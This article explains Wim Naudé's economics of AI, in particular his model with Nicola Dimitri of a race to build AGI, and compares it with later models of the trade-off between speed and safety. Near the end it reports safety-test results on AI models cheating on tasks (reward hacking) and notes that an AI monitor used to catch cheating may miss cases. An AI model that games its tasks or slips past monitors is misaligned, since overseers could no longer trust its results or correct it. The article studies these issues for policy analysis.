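# Wim Naudé on the race for artificial general intelligence and public policy

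## Who is Wim Naudé, and what does he expect from AI in the near term?

Wim Naudé is a South African-born economist who studies innovation, entrepreneurship and development. Since 2018 he has also written about the economics of artificial intelligence (AI). With Nicola Dimitri, an economist at the University of Siena, he built one of the first economic models of a race to develop artificial general intelligence, a machine that could apply human-level intelligence to any kind of problem. No such machine existed when they wrote. Naudé has mostly been sceptical about existing AI, and has argued for years that it will change the economy less than its makers promise.

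### From development economics to AI

Naudé began his career in South Africa, in public life as well as economics. According to *Wim Naudé*, a profile on the African development research platform INCLUDE, he served as an African National Congress member in the country's first democratic local government system and sat on the council of Statistics South Africa. His later posts were in Europe. When he published *The race against the robots and the fallacy of the giant cheesecake* in 2019, he worked at UNU-MERIT, the United Nations University's innovation research institute in Maastricht, as well as at Maastricht University, the Maastricht School of Management and RWTH Aachen University in Germany. An OECD profile, *Wim Naudé*, lists him at University College Cork in January 2021. He is now professor of the economics of innovation, trade and development at RWTH Aachen. Since 2013 he has also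 been a research fellow of IZA, a network of labour economists that issues many of his papers.

According to the OECD profile, Naudé, a development economist, took up AI because he studies the stagnation of innovation and entrepreneurship. The profile presents AI as one possible cure, because a tool that helps people find new ideas could speed up innovation in every other field. He turned to AI in 2018. That August, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) circulated the first version of their race model in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*. The same year, Gries and Naudé (2018) asked in *Artificial intelligence, jobs, inequality and productivity* whether AI's effect on work depends on aggregate demand, meaning total spending in the economy.

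### Narrow AI, AGI and the giant cheesecake

Naudé takes much of his vocabulary from writers on AI safety. Narrow AI learns from large amounts of data to do specific tasks, such as playing chess or recommending a product, but cannot transfer the skill to a different field, as artificial general intelligence (AGI) could. Naudé and Dimitri called AGI a "still far-off dream" in their column for general readers, *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, and warned that it might destroy humanity, fall into the hands of terrorists or dictators, or benefit only an elite.

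That warning concerns two separate problems. The control problem, or alignment problem, is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it with a machine whose goal is to prevent all harm to humans. Such a machine might stop people from crossing the street, because every crossing carries a small chance of injury. The political problem, which Naudé and Dimitri take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is how to ensure that whoever controls a powerful AI uses it for the common good. Solving the first problem does not solve the second, because a perfectly obedient AGI would also obey a dictator. Naudé and Dimitri call an AGI that does not serve human welfare "unfriendly".

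Yudkowsky also uses the example of a giant cheesecake to criticize visions of the future that leap "directly from capability to actuality". In the example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them, without considering whether its goals would include building them. The criticism applies to both utopians and doomsayers, because an AI that could cure every disease or kill everyone wouldn't necessarily do either.

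Several of Naudé's reasons for expecting modest effects from AI rest on the difference between what a machine can do and what firms will use it for. A firm may decline to pay for a machine that can do a task, or may not know how to fit it into its work.

### "Neither Utopian nor apocalyptic"

Naudé (2019), in *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake*, surveyed the economic literature and concluded that neither massive job losses nor a "Singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, was imminent. A journal published the survey in 2021 as *Artificial intelligence: neither Utopian nor apocalyptic impacts soon*. Both versions give nearly the same reasons. AI based on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was expensive and hard for businesses to adopt, and it created jobs as well as displacing them. His wording on superintelligence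 softened slightly, from calling deep learning "an unlikely route" to it in 2019 to saying it "may not be the route" in 2021.

On jobs, Naudé first argued that the alarming forecasts depend heavily on how the forecaster counts. IZA's *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake*, a summary of the survey, lists this among his main findings, along with the observation that automation may change the tasks within a job more than it removes the job. The works he cites show how much the estimates vary with the method. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne rated whole occupations and put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers do, which vary a great deal within one occupation, and arrived at about 9% across the OECD countries. Both figures describe what machines could technically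 do and are not forecasts of layoffs.

According to IZA, Naudé also found that AI may spread through the economy much more slowly than people assume, that innovation in AI was slowing down, and that AI needs complementary investments and innovations before it brings economic gains. His reading on productivity included Robert Gordon, who holds that the great inventions are behind us, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who expect the gains to come late, once firms have reorganised around the new technology. Both views explain slow growth, but they imply quite different futures, which matters for judging Naudé's views today.

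Neither version's abstract gives a date for "soon." The forecast depends on AI being costly, firms finding it hard to use, and the possibility that the current method leads nowhere near superintelligence, so it would no longer hold if those conditions changed. As a caution, Naudé cited Amara's Law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He was forecasting only the years just ahead and expected the long run to look different.

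### A first test: COVID-19

In *Artificial intelligence vs COVID-19*, Naudé (2020) reviewed what AI had contributed to the pandemic response by April 2020 and concluded that it had not yet made an impact. He looked at four uses: tracking and predicting the spread of the disease, diagnosis and prognosis, the search for treatments and vaccines, and social control.

An AI-based model at HealthMap, a service of Boston Children's Hospital, raised one of the first alarms about COVID-19 on 30 December 2019, about half an hour before a scientist at a rival monitoring programme did. After that, AI was of little help in tracking the disease, which Naudé attributed to a shortage of useful data and an excess of noise. Prediction models learn from past cases, which a new virus lacks. One model that predicted which patients would develop acute respiratory distress was trained on data from 53 people in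 two Chinese hospitals, and another, which predicted deaths, on data from 29 patients in Wuhan. Meanwhile, social media chatter grew as the infection spread, and forecasters had to filter it before they could see any trend. Google Flu Trends, which tried to track influenza through web searches, had already failed in a similar way. Models that extrapolate from past behaviour also fail when everyone's behaviour changes at once. Most forecasters therefore kept to standard epidemiological models, which divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and need no machine learning.

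Social control was the exception, because cameras that measure temperature or recognise faces do not need to be trained on past COVID-19 cases. Naudé expected governments to use these cameras more, and worried that they would keep the surveillance after the pandemic.

Later work supported him on diagnosis. Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for models that detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening and 61 after a quality check, and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. Their explanation only partly overlaps with his. He stressed small and unrepresentative samples, while they found flawed methods as well as biases, which better data alone would not have fixed. A broader review, *The Promise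 of AI in Detection, Diagnosis, and Epidemiology for Combating COVID-19*, also found few successful deployments, with limited access to data and a lack of outside evaluation among the reasons.

He was too pessimistic about treatments. He mentioned baricitinib, an arthritis drug that researchers had identified with the help of AI as a candidate against COVID-19, but thought such treatments were unlikely to arrive in time to be of much use. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised baricitinib for emergency use that November. Repurposing an approved drug is much quicker than developing a new one, which he overlooked in his general argument that trials take too long.

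### Could AI make growth explode?

By 2024 some economists were asking a bolder question: whether AI could push growth to 30% a year. Naudé (2024), in *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, thought it unlikely, and here his argument is mathematical. It starts from the "ideas production function" of growth theory, which in its usual form is

new ideas = (sP)^λ × a^ϕ

where P is the population, s the share of people who do research and a the stock of existing ideas. The exponent λ measures what happens when more people do research at once. Below one, they tread on each other's toes. The exponent ϕ measures how far old ideas help in finding new ones. If ϕ is below one, each further percentage point of growth takes more research than the last, and ideas are getting harder to find.

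When the population grows at a rate n and the research share stays constant, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn/(1 − ϕ). Naudé then lets AI automate a share α of research jobs. The growth rate becomes λn/(β − α), where β is the degree to which ideas get harder to find without AI. As α approaches β, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the growth rate rises without limit. If β is 0.10, automating a tenth of research jobs would be enough to cause this.

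The outcome depends on the size of β, and the best-known estimate is well above any possible value of α. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put ϕ at −2.1 for the United States, which makes β equal to 3.1, while α is a share and cannot exceed one. If population grows by 1% a year and λ equals one, automating every research job raises the growth of ideas from about 0.3% to about 0.5% a year, which is far from an explosion.

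Naudé also reports a rival estimate by Klüppel and Knott, who put ϕ slightly above one, which means that ideas are not getting harder to find. But they put λ at −0.10, which means that adding researchers lowers output. Naudé fears that AI will make such crowding worse, for instance by producing more routine work and unreliable results. He also cites his simulations with Derick Almeida and Tiago Neves Sequeira, in which growth exploded only under very unlikely combinations of parameters.

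The weak point is his openly stated assumption that the number of researchers is tied to the human population. If machines could do the whole job of a researcher, the number of researchers would grow with investment in computers, and n would no longer depend on the birth rate. Naudé knew of this second route to explosive growth but set it aside because he considered labour that can be manufactured "still only science fiction". His result therefore applies to AI as an aid to research and has little bearing on AGI.

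### Stagnation, oil and water

Naudé (2024) took a harder tone later that year in *What They Don’t Teach You about Artificial Intelligence at Business School*, a keynote address at the Johannesburg Business School. He claimed that there is no fourth industrial revolution, a World Economic Forum phrase that covers AI, 3D printing, the Internet of Things and other digital technologies. He argued that a real industrial revolution shows up in productivity, but British labour productivity growth peaked in the 1970s and has declined since. Computers and the internet interrupted the decline only briefly, around the turn of the century.

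The second claim extends this to the whole rich world, which he says has been in a "Great Stagnation" since the 1970s. He attributes much of it to energy. Cheap fossil fuel powered the growth of the previous two centuries, oil prices rose permanently after 1973, and growth in the advanced economies fell. He adds that patents have become narrower and that scientific papers break less often with earlier work.

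Naudé thought AI could not rescue these economies because it needs too much of the resources that are already scarce. He cited a forecast that data centres would double their electricity use between 2022 and 2026, to about as much as Japan consumes, and another that AI data centres would need almost 7 billion cubic metres of water a year by 2027, more than Denmark uses. A query to a generative AI system took about ten times the energy of a Google search. He also thought demand was failing, since most people who tried ChatGPT had not come back and OpenAI was losing billions. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Naudé thought AI might be heading for another "winter", a collapse of interest and investment like that of the 1970s. He saw military contracts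 as the industry's remaining source of large profits, and repeated the energy writer Richard Heinberg's suggestion that it may be best to bid AI "a quick farewell".

The historical part of Naudé's argument is stronger than his forecast. Slow productivity growth since the 1970s is well documented, and it counts against claims that a revolution was under way. But the British series he uses ends in 2012, before almost all of the AI in question existed, so it cannot show what that AI will do. The link with oil rests mainly on two trends that move in opposite directions over the same decades, when much else also changed. His forecast has shifted since 2021, when the obstacles he described were cost and slow adoption, which might disappear with time. By 2024 they included physical limits, which would get worse as AI grew.

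### The forecasts against the evidence of 2026

Naudé has been wrong about AI's capability. To show how little AI had achieved, he quoted the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who said that the smartest systems have "less common sense than a house cat". The remark was already five years old when Naudé used it in Johannesburg, and he repeated it that October on a slide in *Artificial Intelligence: A New Beginning, or the End of Entrepreneurship?* (Naudé, 2024). In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported it under the title *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day.

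Software provides similar evidence, with more direct relevance to the economy. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. The engineer who led the work estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

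Naudé used LeCun's house cat comparison as evidence that AI had disappointed as a technology, and it no longer supports that claim. One could still defend it as a remark about common sense, which proving a theorem doesn't test. Naudé's 2019 finding that innovation in AI was slowing down has not held up either.

His economic forecasts have held up much better. Jason Furman, an economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI and from shareholders' wealth, whereas Naudé doubted the gains from using AI. Furman calls the signs of gains from use "debatable and not large". Adoption has been gradual, as Naudé expected. Census Bureau figures that Fortune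 reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%, which is substantial but hardly revolutionary. None of these figures measures employment, so they leave his forecast about jobs untested.

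The more specific predictions of 2024 did worse. Users came back, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion a week in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Investment rose steeply, and there was no AI winter. Naudé's slides showed a forecast that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, but use has grown more slowly. The trade publication Enlit World, in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026), gives about 485 terawatt-hours for 2025, and the International Energy Agency now expects use to reach 1,000 in 2030. The agency does count delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the constraints on data centres, but so far these have slowed the expansion without stopping it.

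The weak productivity figures fit both of the explanations in Naudé's 2019 reading list. If Brynjolfsson and his co-authors are right, firms are still reorganising and the gains will come, roughly as Amara's Law suggests. But stagnation and scarce energy will keep those gains small if Naudé's 2024 view is right. The OECD's latest estimates, described in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), reflect the same uncertainty. They project AI's yearly productivity gains in seven rich economies over the next decade, with separate scenarios for slow, medium and fast adoption. A quarter of businesses use AI and the share is rising gradually, which is compatible with either explanation.

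## How does the model of the AGI race work, and what does it show?

Naudé and Dimitri built on an earlier model from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used that model to ask how much safety a team would give up to finish first. Naudé and Dimitri asked which teams would enter the race and how much they would spend. Their policy advice depends on the answers to both papers' questions, but their own model covers only entry and spending.

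### A race in which teams choose how safe to be

In the Oxford model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

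A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the gaps in skill are usually too wide for a team to close by taking more risks.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a chance of 1/n of winning, and in that case the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the loss balance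 when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

if μ is below en, and zero otherwise. With e and μ both equal to 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Each extra team makes it less likely that any given team would have won anyway, so each has less to lose by gambling.

With the same values of e and μ, the risk rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five if each team knows its own capability, and it is just as high if every team knows everyone's. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. It sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, so a close race is dangerous however capable the leaders are.

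Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. This is an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger, and Naudé and Dimitri's summary of the paper leaves it out. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the formula gives a risk of about 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win among five teams than between two. The effect is small, and it disappears if capabilities are public. The risk then rises from about 12% with two teams to 27% with five.

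### Which teams enter

Naudé and Dimitri treat the race as an all-pay contest, a competition in which every entrant bears the cost of its effort and losers get nothing back. They follow a line of work that goes back to Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of contests, in which spending more raises a player's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In their version, a team that invests x against a rival's y wins with probability

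p = a·x / (b + x + y)

One can picture this as a lottery in which each unit of investment buys a ticket. The parameter b is the number of tickets that the house keeps for itself, and a is the chance that a winning ticket pays out. So b stands for the difficulty of the research, and a is a ceiling on the team's chance of success, which it cannot exceed however much it spends. With b above zero or a below one, it is possible that nobody builds an AGI. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs c. (In this model c is a cost and has nothing to do with the capability c of the Oxford model.)

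The crucial assumption concerns what the teams want. Naudé and Dimitri's teams maximise their chance of winning, provided that they expect at least to break even. More investment always raises p, so a team goes on spending until its expected profit, p − cx, falls to zero. Setting a·x/(b + x + y) equal to cx and solving for x gives

x = ρ − y, where ρ = a/c − b

They call ρ the team's competition coefficient. It is the largest combined investment by the team and its rival at which the team still breaks even.

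Naudé and Dimitri give no numerical example, so this one is invented to illustrate the result. Let a be 0.4 for team 1 and 0.3 for team 2, and let both have b = 0.5 and c = 0.2. Then ρ is 1.5 for team 1 and 1.0 for team 2. Suppose team 2 invests 1.0 first. Team 1 can add 0.5 and still break even, but this raises total investment to 1.5, above the 1.0 at which team 2 breaks even. Team 2 cuts back to 0.5, team 1 expands to 1.0, team 2 drops out, and team 1 then invests 1.5 alone. Team 2 has no reason to return, because a first unit of investment would bring it at most 0.15 and cost 0.20.

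This is Naudé and Dimitri's Proposition 1. Only the team with the highest ρ enters, and no team enters if none has a positive ρ. This holds for any number of teams, except when teams tie for the highest ρ, in which case they can divide the investment between them in any proportion. In the example, team 1 builds the AGI with probability 0.30 at a cost of 0.30, so its expected profit is zero even though it has no active competitor.

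### Where the lone entrant comes from

It would be unusual for a monopolist to spend its whole expected prize, so Naudé and Dimitri also consider a leading team that maximises profit while its weaker rival still maximises its chance of winning. The leader then stops investing earlier, when one more unit would cost more than it adds to the expected prize. That may leave room for the weaker team to compete. The table shows the outcomes for the two invented teams. It also includes a case that Naudé and Dimitri don't consider, in which both teams maximise profit.

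| What the teams maximise | Investment of team 1 | Investment of team 2 | Chance that team 1 wins | Chance that team 2 wins | Total chance of AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both: chance of winning | 1.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Team 1: profit; team 2: chance of winning | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Both: profit | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Proposition 2 shows that when only team 1 seeks profit, both teams enter, and the weaker one becomes the more likely winner. One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses the effect of goals, with more competitors when the strongest firm cares about winning.

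Both teams also enter when both seek profit. The result that only one team enters therefore depends on the assumption that the strongest team will spend everything it can justify on winning. That assumption might fit a government laboratory, or a company whose founders believe they must be first. It is a strange default for an industry of commercial firms, and Naudé and Dimitri don't defend it at any length.

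AGI is also less likely when more teams are active. A single determined team reaches AGI with probability 0.30, while two profit-seeking teams together reach it with probability 0.22, because they invest less than half as much in total. Anyone who fears AGI itself, rather than a careless version of it, would have some reason to prefer the race with more teams.

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that because AGI is so difficult, the number of competing teams "is unlikely ever to be very large". Their equilibrium doesn't support this reasoning. If b rises equally for both teams in the example, team 1 remains the only entrant until b reaches 2.0, and beyond that nobody enters, so greater difficulty removes the only entrant instead of reducing many teams to a few. The argument works much better if both teams maximise profit. Team 2 then competes while b is below 1.125 and drops out above that, leaving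 team 1 alone, so harder research does drive out the weaker competitor.

### The missing choice of safety

The two models cover almost entirely different choices. In the Oxford model, teams choose their level of safety, but taking part requires no investment and no team can stay out. Naudé and Dimitri's teams choose whether to enter and how much to invest, but nothing they do affects how friendly the resulting AGI is. In the 2018 version, Naudé and Dimitri call the small number of teams "a positive conclusion", arguing that control becomes harder as more teams compete. They took this argument from Armstrong and colleagues, and it cannot be derived from their own equations.

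Borrowing from the Oxford model is defensible because Naudé and Dimitri's teams know one another's coefficients, which resembles that model's public-information case, where extra teams always add to the risk. But in that case the winner's safety depends on its lead over the next team, and something similar happens if safety is added to Naudé and Dimitri's model. If precautions raise a team's unit cost, c, team 1 can let c rise from 0.20 to just under 0.27 and remain the only entrant. If it spends any more on safety, its ρ falls below 1.0, and a team 2 that takes no precautions takes over the race. If team 2 were nearly as good, with a = 0.39 instead of 0.3, team 1 could raise its cost by less than 3%.

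In both cases only one team is active, but the leader has far less room for caution in the second. A rival that stays out of the race can put as much pressure on safety as one that takes part, so counting the active teams, as Naudé and Dimitri do, misses part of the danger.

### How many teams are racing?

Naudé and Dimitri thought that perhaps half a dozen teams in the world could seriously compete for AGI. As evidence, they cited American patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated. They noted in a footnote that these data left out Chinese firms such as Tencent and Alibaba.

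The number has held up well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, in September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists them as the same five developers or their parent companies, plus the chip maker Nvidia. But patents were a poor guide to the names, as only Google appears on both the old list and the new one.

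The number of teams in the race depends on the standard for counting them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, calls the frontier a two-horse race and puts their commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and $750 billion. A lower standard would include China, which has no developer among Epoch's five. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. Computing power is also spread beyond the leaders. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half.

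There are few teams, as Naudé and Dimitri expected, but their model predicts only one. Even if the top two teams were nearly tied, with ρ at 1.50 and 1.49, the second would stay out. The figure of half a dozen teams was an observation about the industry in 2018, not a result of the equations.

Profit-seeking would explain why several firms are competing, as the table suggests. Another likely reason is that firms earn money long before anyone has an AGI. Parekh puts annualised revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, so at least two firms are getting a return on their investments while the race continues. In Naudé and Dimitri's basic model, a losing team gets nothing. When they extend the model to allow a second prize for a lesser AI, still only one team enters.

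### Safety and speed in the models of 2026

Several economists have recently modelled how competing firms choose between speed and safety, a component that Naudé and Dimitri had to borrow. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes the resulting AGI more dangerous. This gives better grounds for Naudé and Dimitri's preference for few competitors than their own model could.

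Naudé and Dimitri's break-even condition depends on teams always being able to stay out of the race and get zero. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. This undermines the break-even condition, because if staying out offers no protection, the prospect of losses is no longer enough to keep a team out of the race.

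Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm has enough to spend on precautions as well as speed, but with many firms they make the outcome more dangerous. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, more investment only raises the chance of success, so they could not distinguish these two cases.

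The numbers in Gan's model describe a scenario and are not estimates. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, while its share for safety research is fixed at 5%. Gan assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe with three laboratories racing, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and from it calculated a chance of 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. Most of the benefit of having fewer competitors therefore comes from going from three to two.

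According to Gan, the race has two causes. A laboratory that speeds up improves its odds of winning the prize, and it bears only part of the extra danger, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' business too. Naudé and Dimitri's model contains only the first cause. In Gan's main scenario, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap in risk between a race and a common speed limit. This figure is the average of the results from removing the prize first and removing it second. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for only 44%. Making the prize smaller would therefore slow the laboratories down, but they would still have a reason to be reckless, because each would bear only part of the danger it adds.

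Gan also tests the effect of requiring every laboratory to devote more resources to safety. When the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the laboratories increase their capability research from 50% of computing power to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, whereas it would be about 4% with the same safety share and a common speed limit. Laboratories that feel safer can risk going faster, and competition pushes them to do so. This response cannot occur in the Oxford model, which defines safety and speed as opposites.

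In all the models so far, teams choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At levels in between, either pattern can be an equilibrium, so two identical industries could behave quite differently.

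Information also has a different effect in a long race than in a single round. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know how capable the others are. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The findings differ because teams in a single round can use the information only to judge how much safety to sacrifice, while teams in a long race can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back.

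## Would the proposed remedies make the race safer?

Naudé and Dimitri considered a complete ban on work towards AGI, on the grounds that the risk to humanity's existence overrides everything else. They dismissed it as not feasible without arguing the point, but other parts of their paper suggest a reason. The first firm or government laboratory to build an AGI might dominate the world, so developers would be strongly tempted to break a ban, and the Chinese government was already aiming to lead the world in AI by 2030.

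They instead proposed four milder remedies: a second prize, public procurement, a tax and patent law reform. The table applies these to the two invented teams from the previous section, which differ only in their maximum chance of success (a = 0.4 for team 1 and 0.3 for team 2, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.2 for both). Each team maximises its chance of winning, so only the one with the higher competition coefficient, ρ = a/c − b, invests.

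| Policy | Team that enters | Investment | Chance of AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Team 1 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Second prize worth 0.2 | Team 1 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 50% tax on both teams | Team 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 50% tax on team 1 only | Team 2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Government pays 30% of team 2's costs | Team 2 | 1.64 | 0.23 |
| Patents double the prize | Team 1 | 3.5 | 0.35 |

### A second prize

A second prize rewards an advanced AI that falls short of the dominant AGI. If the prize is worth a fraction α of an AGI's value, and d is a team's maximum chance of building only the lesser AI, the team invests as though the value of its a were a + αd. In the table, α is 0.2 and d is 0.5, which raises team 1's ρ from 1.5 to 2.0. Because the same research leads to both kinds of AI, a government that pays for the lesser one also makes an AGI more likely.

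In Naudé and Dimitri's algebra, the second prize acts as a negative tax with a rate of −αd/a, which here is −25%. A government that offered this prize and also put a 25% tax on AGI would leave team 1's investment unchanged. They warn in their abstract that an intermediate prize makes public control more urgent, yet they recommend it as a safeguard.

Their reason is that higher stakes would force teams to invest more, so fewer could afford to take part, and those that remained would build a better AGI. In their column for general readers, Naudé and Dimitri write that the prize would improve both the quality of the AGI and the chance that someone invents it. The model includes only the effect on the chance of invention. The prize also can't reduce the number of entrants in the model, because there is only one to begin with. It can even start a race. If b were 2.1, neither team would invest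 without the prize, but team 1 would invest 0.4 with it.

A second prize lowers the chance of AGI in one case, which they don't discuss. Suppose the prize is worth 0.6 and team 2 is better at the lesser AI, with a d of 0.7 against team 1's 0.5. Team 2 then has the higher coefficient and takes over the race. Since team 2 is worse at AGI, the chance of AGI falls to 0.26. But such a prize would have to be very large to compete with what Anthropic and OpenAI already earn from lesser AI.

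### A tax on unfriendly AGI

Under the third proposal, a government would announce in advance a tax on whichever team builds the AGI. It would give the AGI a friendliness score f, from 0 for the most undesirable to 1 for the most desirable, and set the tax rate at t = 1 − f. The tax lowers the team's competition coefficient to (1 − t)a/c − b. With no rival, team 1 cuts its investment by two thirds at a 50% tax and gives up at 75%. A high enough tax therefore works like a ban, at least on teams that insist on breaking even. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms may race at an expected loss, which suggests that some would carry on.

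The tax does the most good when it brings a friendlier team into the race. Suppose team 2 would build a completely friendly AGI and so pay no tax. Once the rate on team 1 exceeds 25%, team 2 has the higher coefficient and displaces it. At a 50% rate, the chance of AGI is 0.20, the same as if both teams paid, but the AGI would be friendly. This result follows directly from Naudé and Dimitri's equations and is the best argument for any of their four remedies.

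In the model, a team's friendliness score f is fixed, so the team can't lower its tax by taking more care. If it could, the tax would work even better. Suppose team 1, with no rival, could raise its score from 0.5 to 1 by letting its unit cost rise from 0.20 to 0.30. Its chance of winning would rise from 0.20 to 0.25, because it would save more in tax than it spent on precautions. Its chance would improve as long as the precautions less than doubled its unit cost.

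These remedies require the government to measure friendliness, and present measures are partial even for existing AI. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It has reports on 78 models, but only 20 of them have results for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. On that test OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so a government could rank models on one kind of behaviour. But the tracker has 17 benchmarks, and to combine them into a single friendliness score, f, someone would have to decide how much cheating on a task counts compared with, say, helping with a biological weapon.

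The scores may also be too high. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating, and treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A tax can influence research only if firms know the scoring rules beforehand, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities.

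A more basic difficulty is that the tax is due only after the AGI exists. If the AGI has killed everyone, or has made its owner more powerful than the tax authority, nobody will collect it, so the tax gives a team that foresees this no reason to hold back.

Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that they treat the world as if it had a single government. They mention tax havens, tax competition and the difficulty of taxing even old-economy firms, and conclude that AI will ultimately need global coordination. In the short term they think the need is "perhaps not acute", since only a handful of countries do most of the advanced research. But their model implies that two countries are enough to cause trouble, because if team 2 works in a country without the tax, it takes over the race at the same 25% threshold, however unfriendly its AGI is. If only a handful of countries matter, a ban should also be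 easier to agree on than they assumed.

### Buying a friendly AGI

Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments introduce the second prize through public procurement of innovation, in which they order a product that does not yet exist and write conditions into the contract. They take examples of such conditions from the philosopher David Chalmers. Internal constraints apply to the AGI's program, which might give it little autonomy or no goals of its own. External constraints apply to its dealings with people. For instance, developers might first create it in a virtual world, though Chalmers doubts they could keep it from all contact with the real one. Governments could also order complementary inventions, but the suggestions for these are speculative and include brain implants and research into uploading minds.

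They also argue that governments should lead the whole effort. They see an AGI as a public good of the "single-best effort" type, which one country or coalition can supply for the benefit of all. A coalition such as the EU should therefore drive its development, they say, and they accept that this would essentially nationalise AGI. But an AGI benefits everyone only if its owner shares it, and their own model assumes that the winner takes all. The political problem would remain if a state kept the gains for itself or used the AGI against its opponents.

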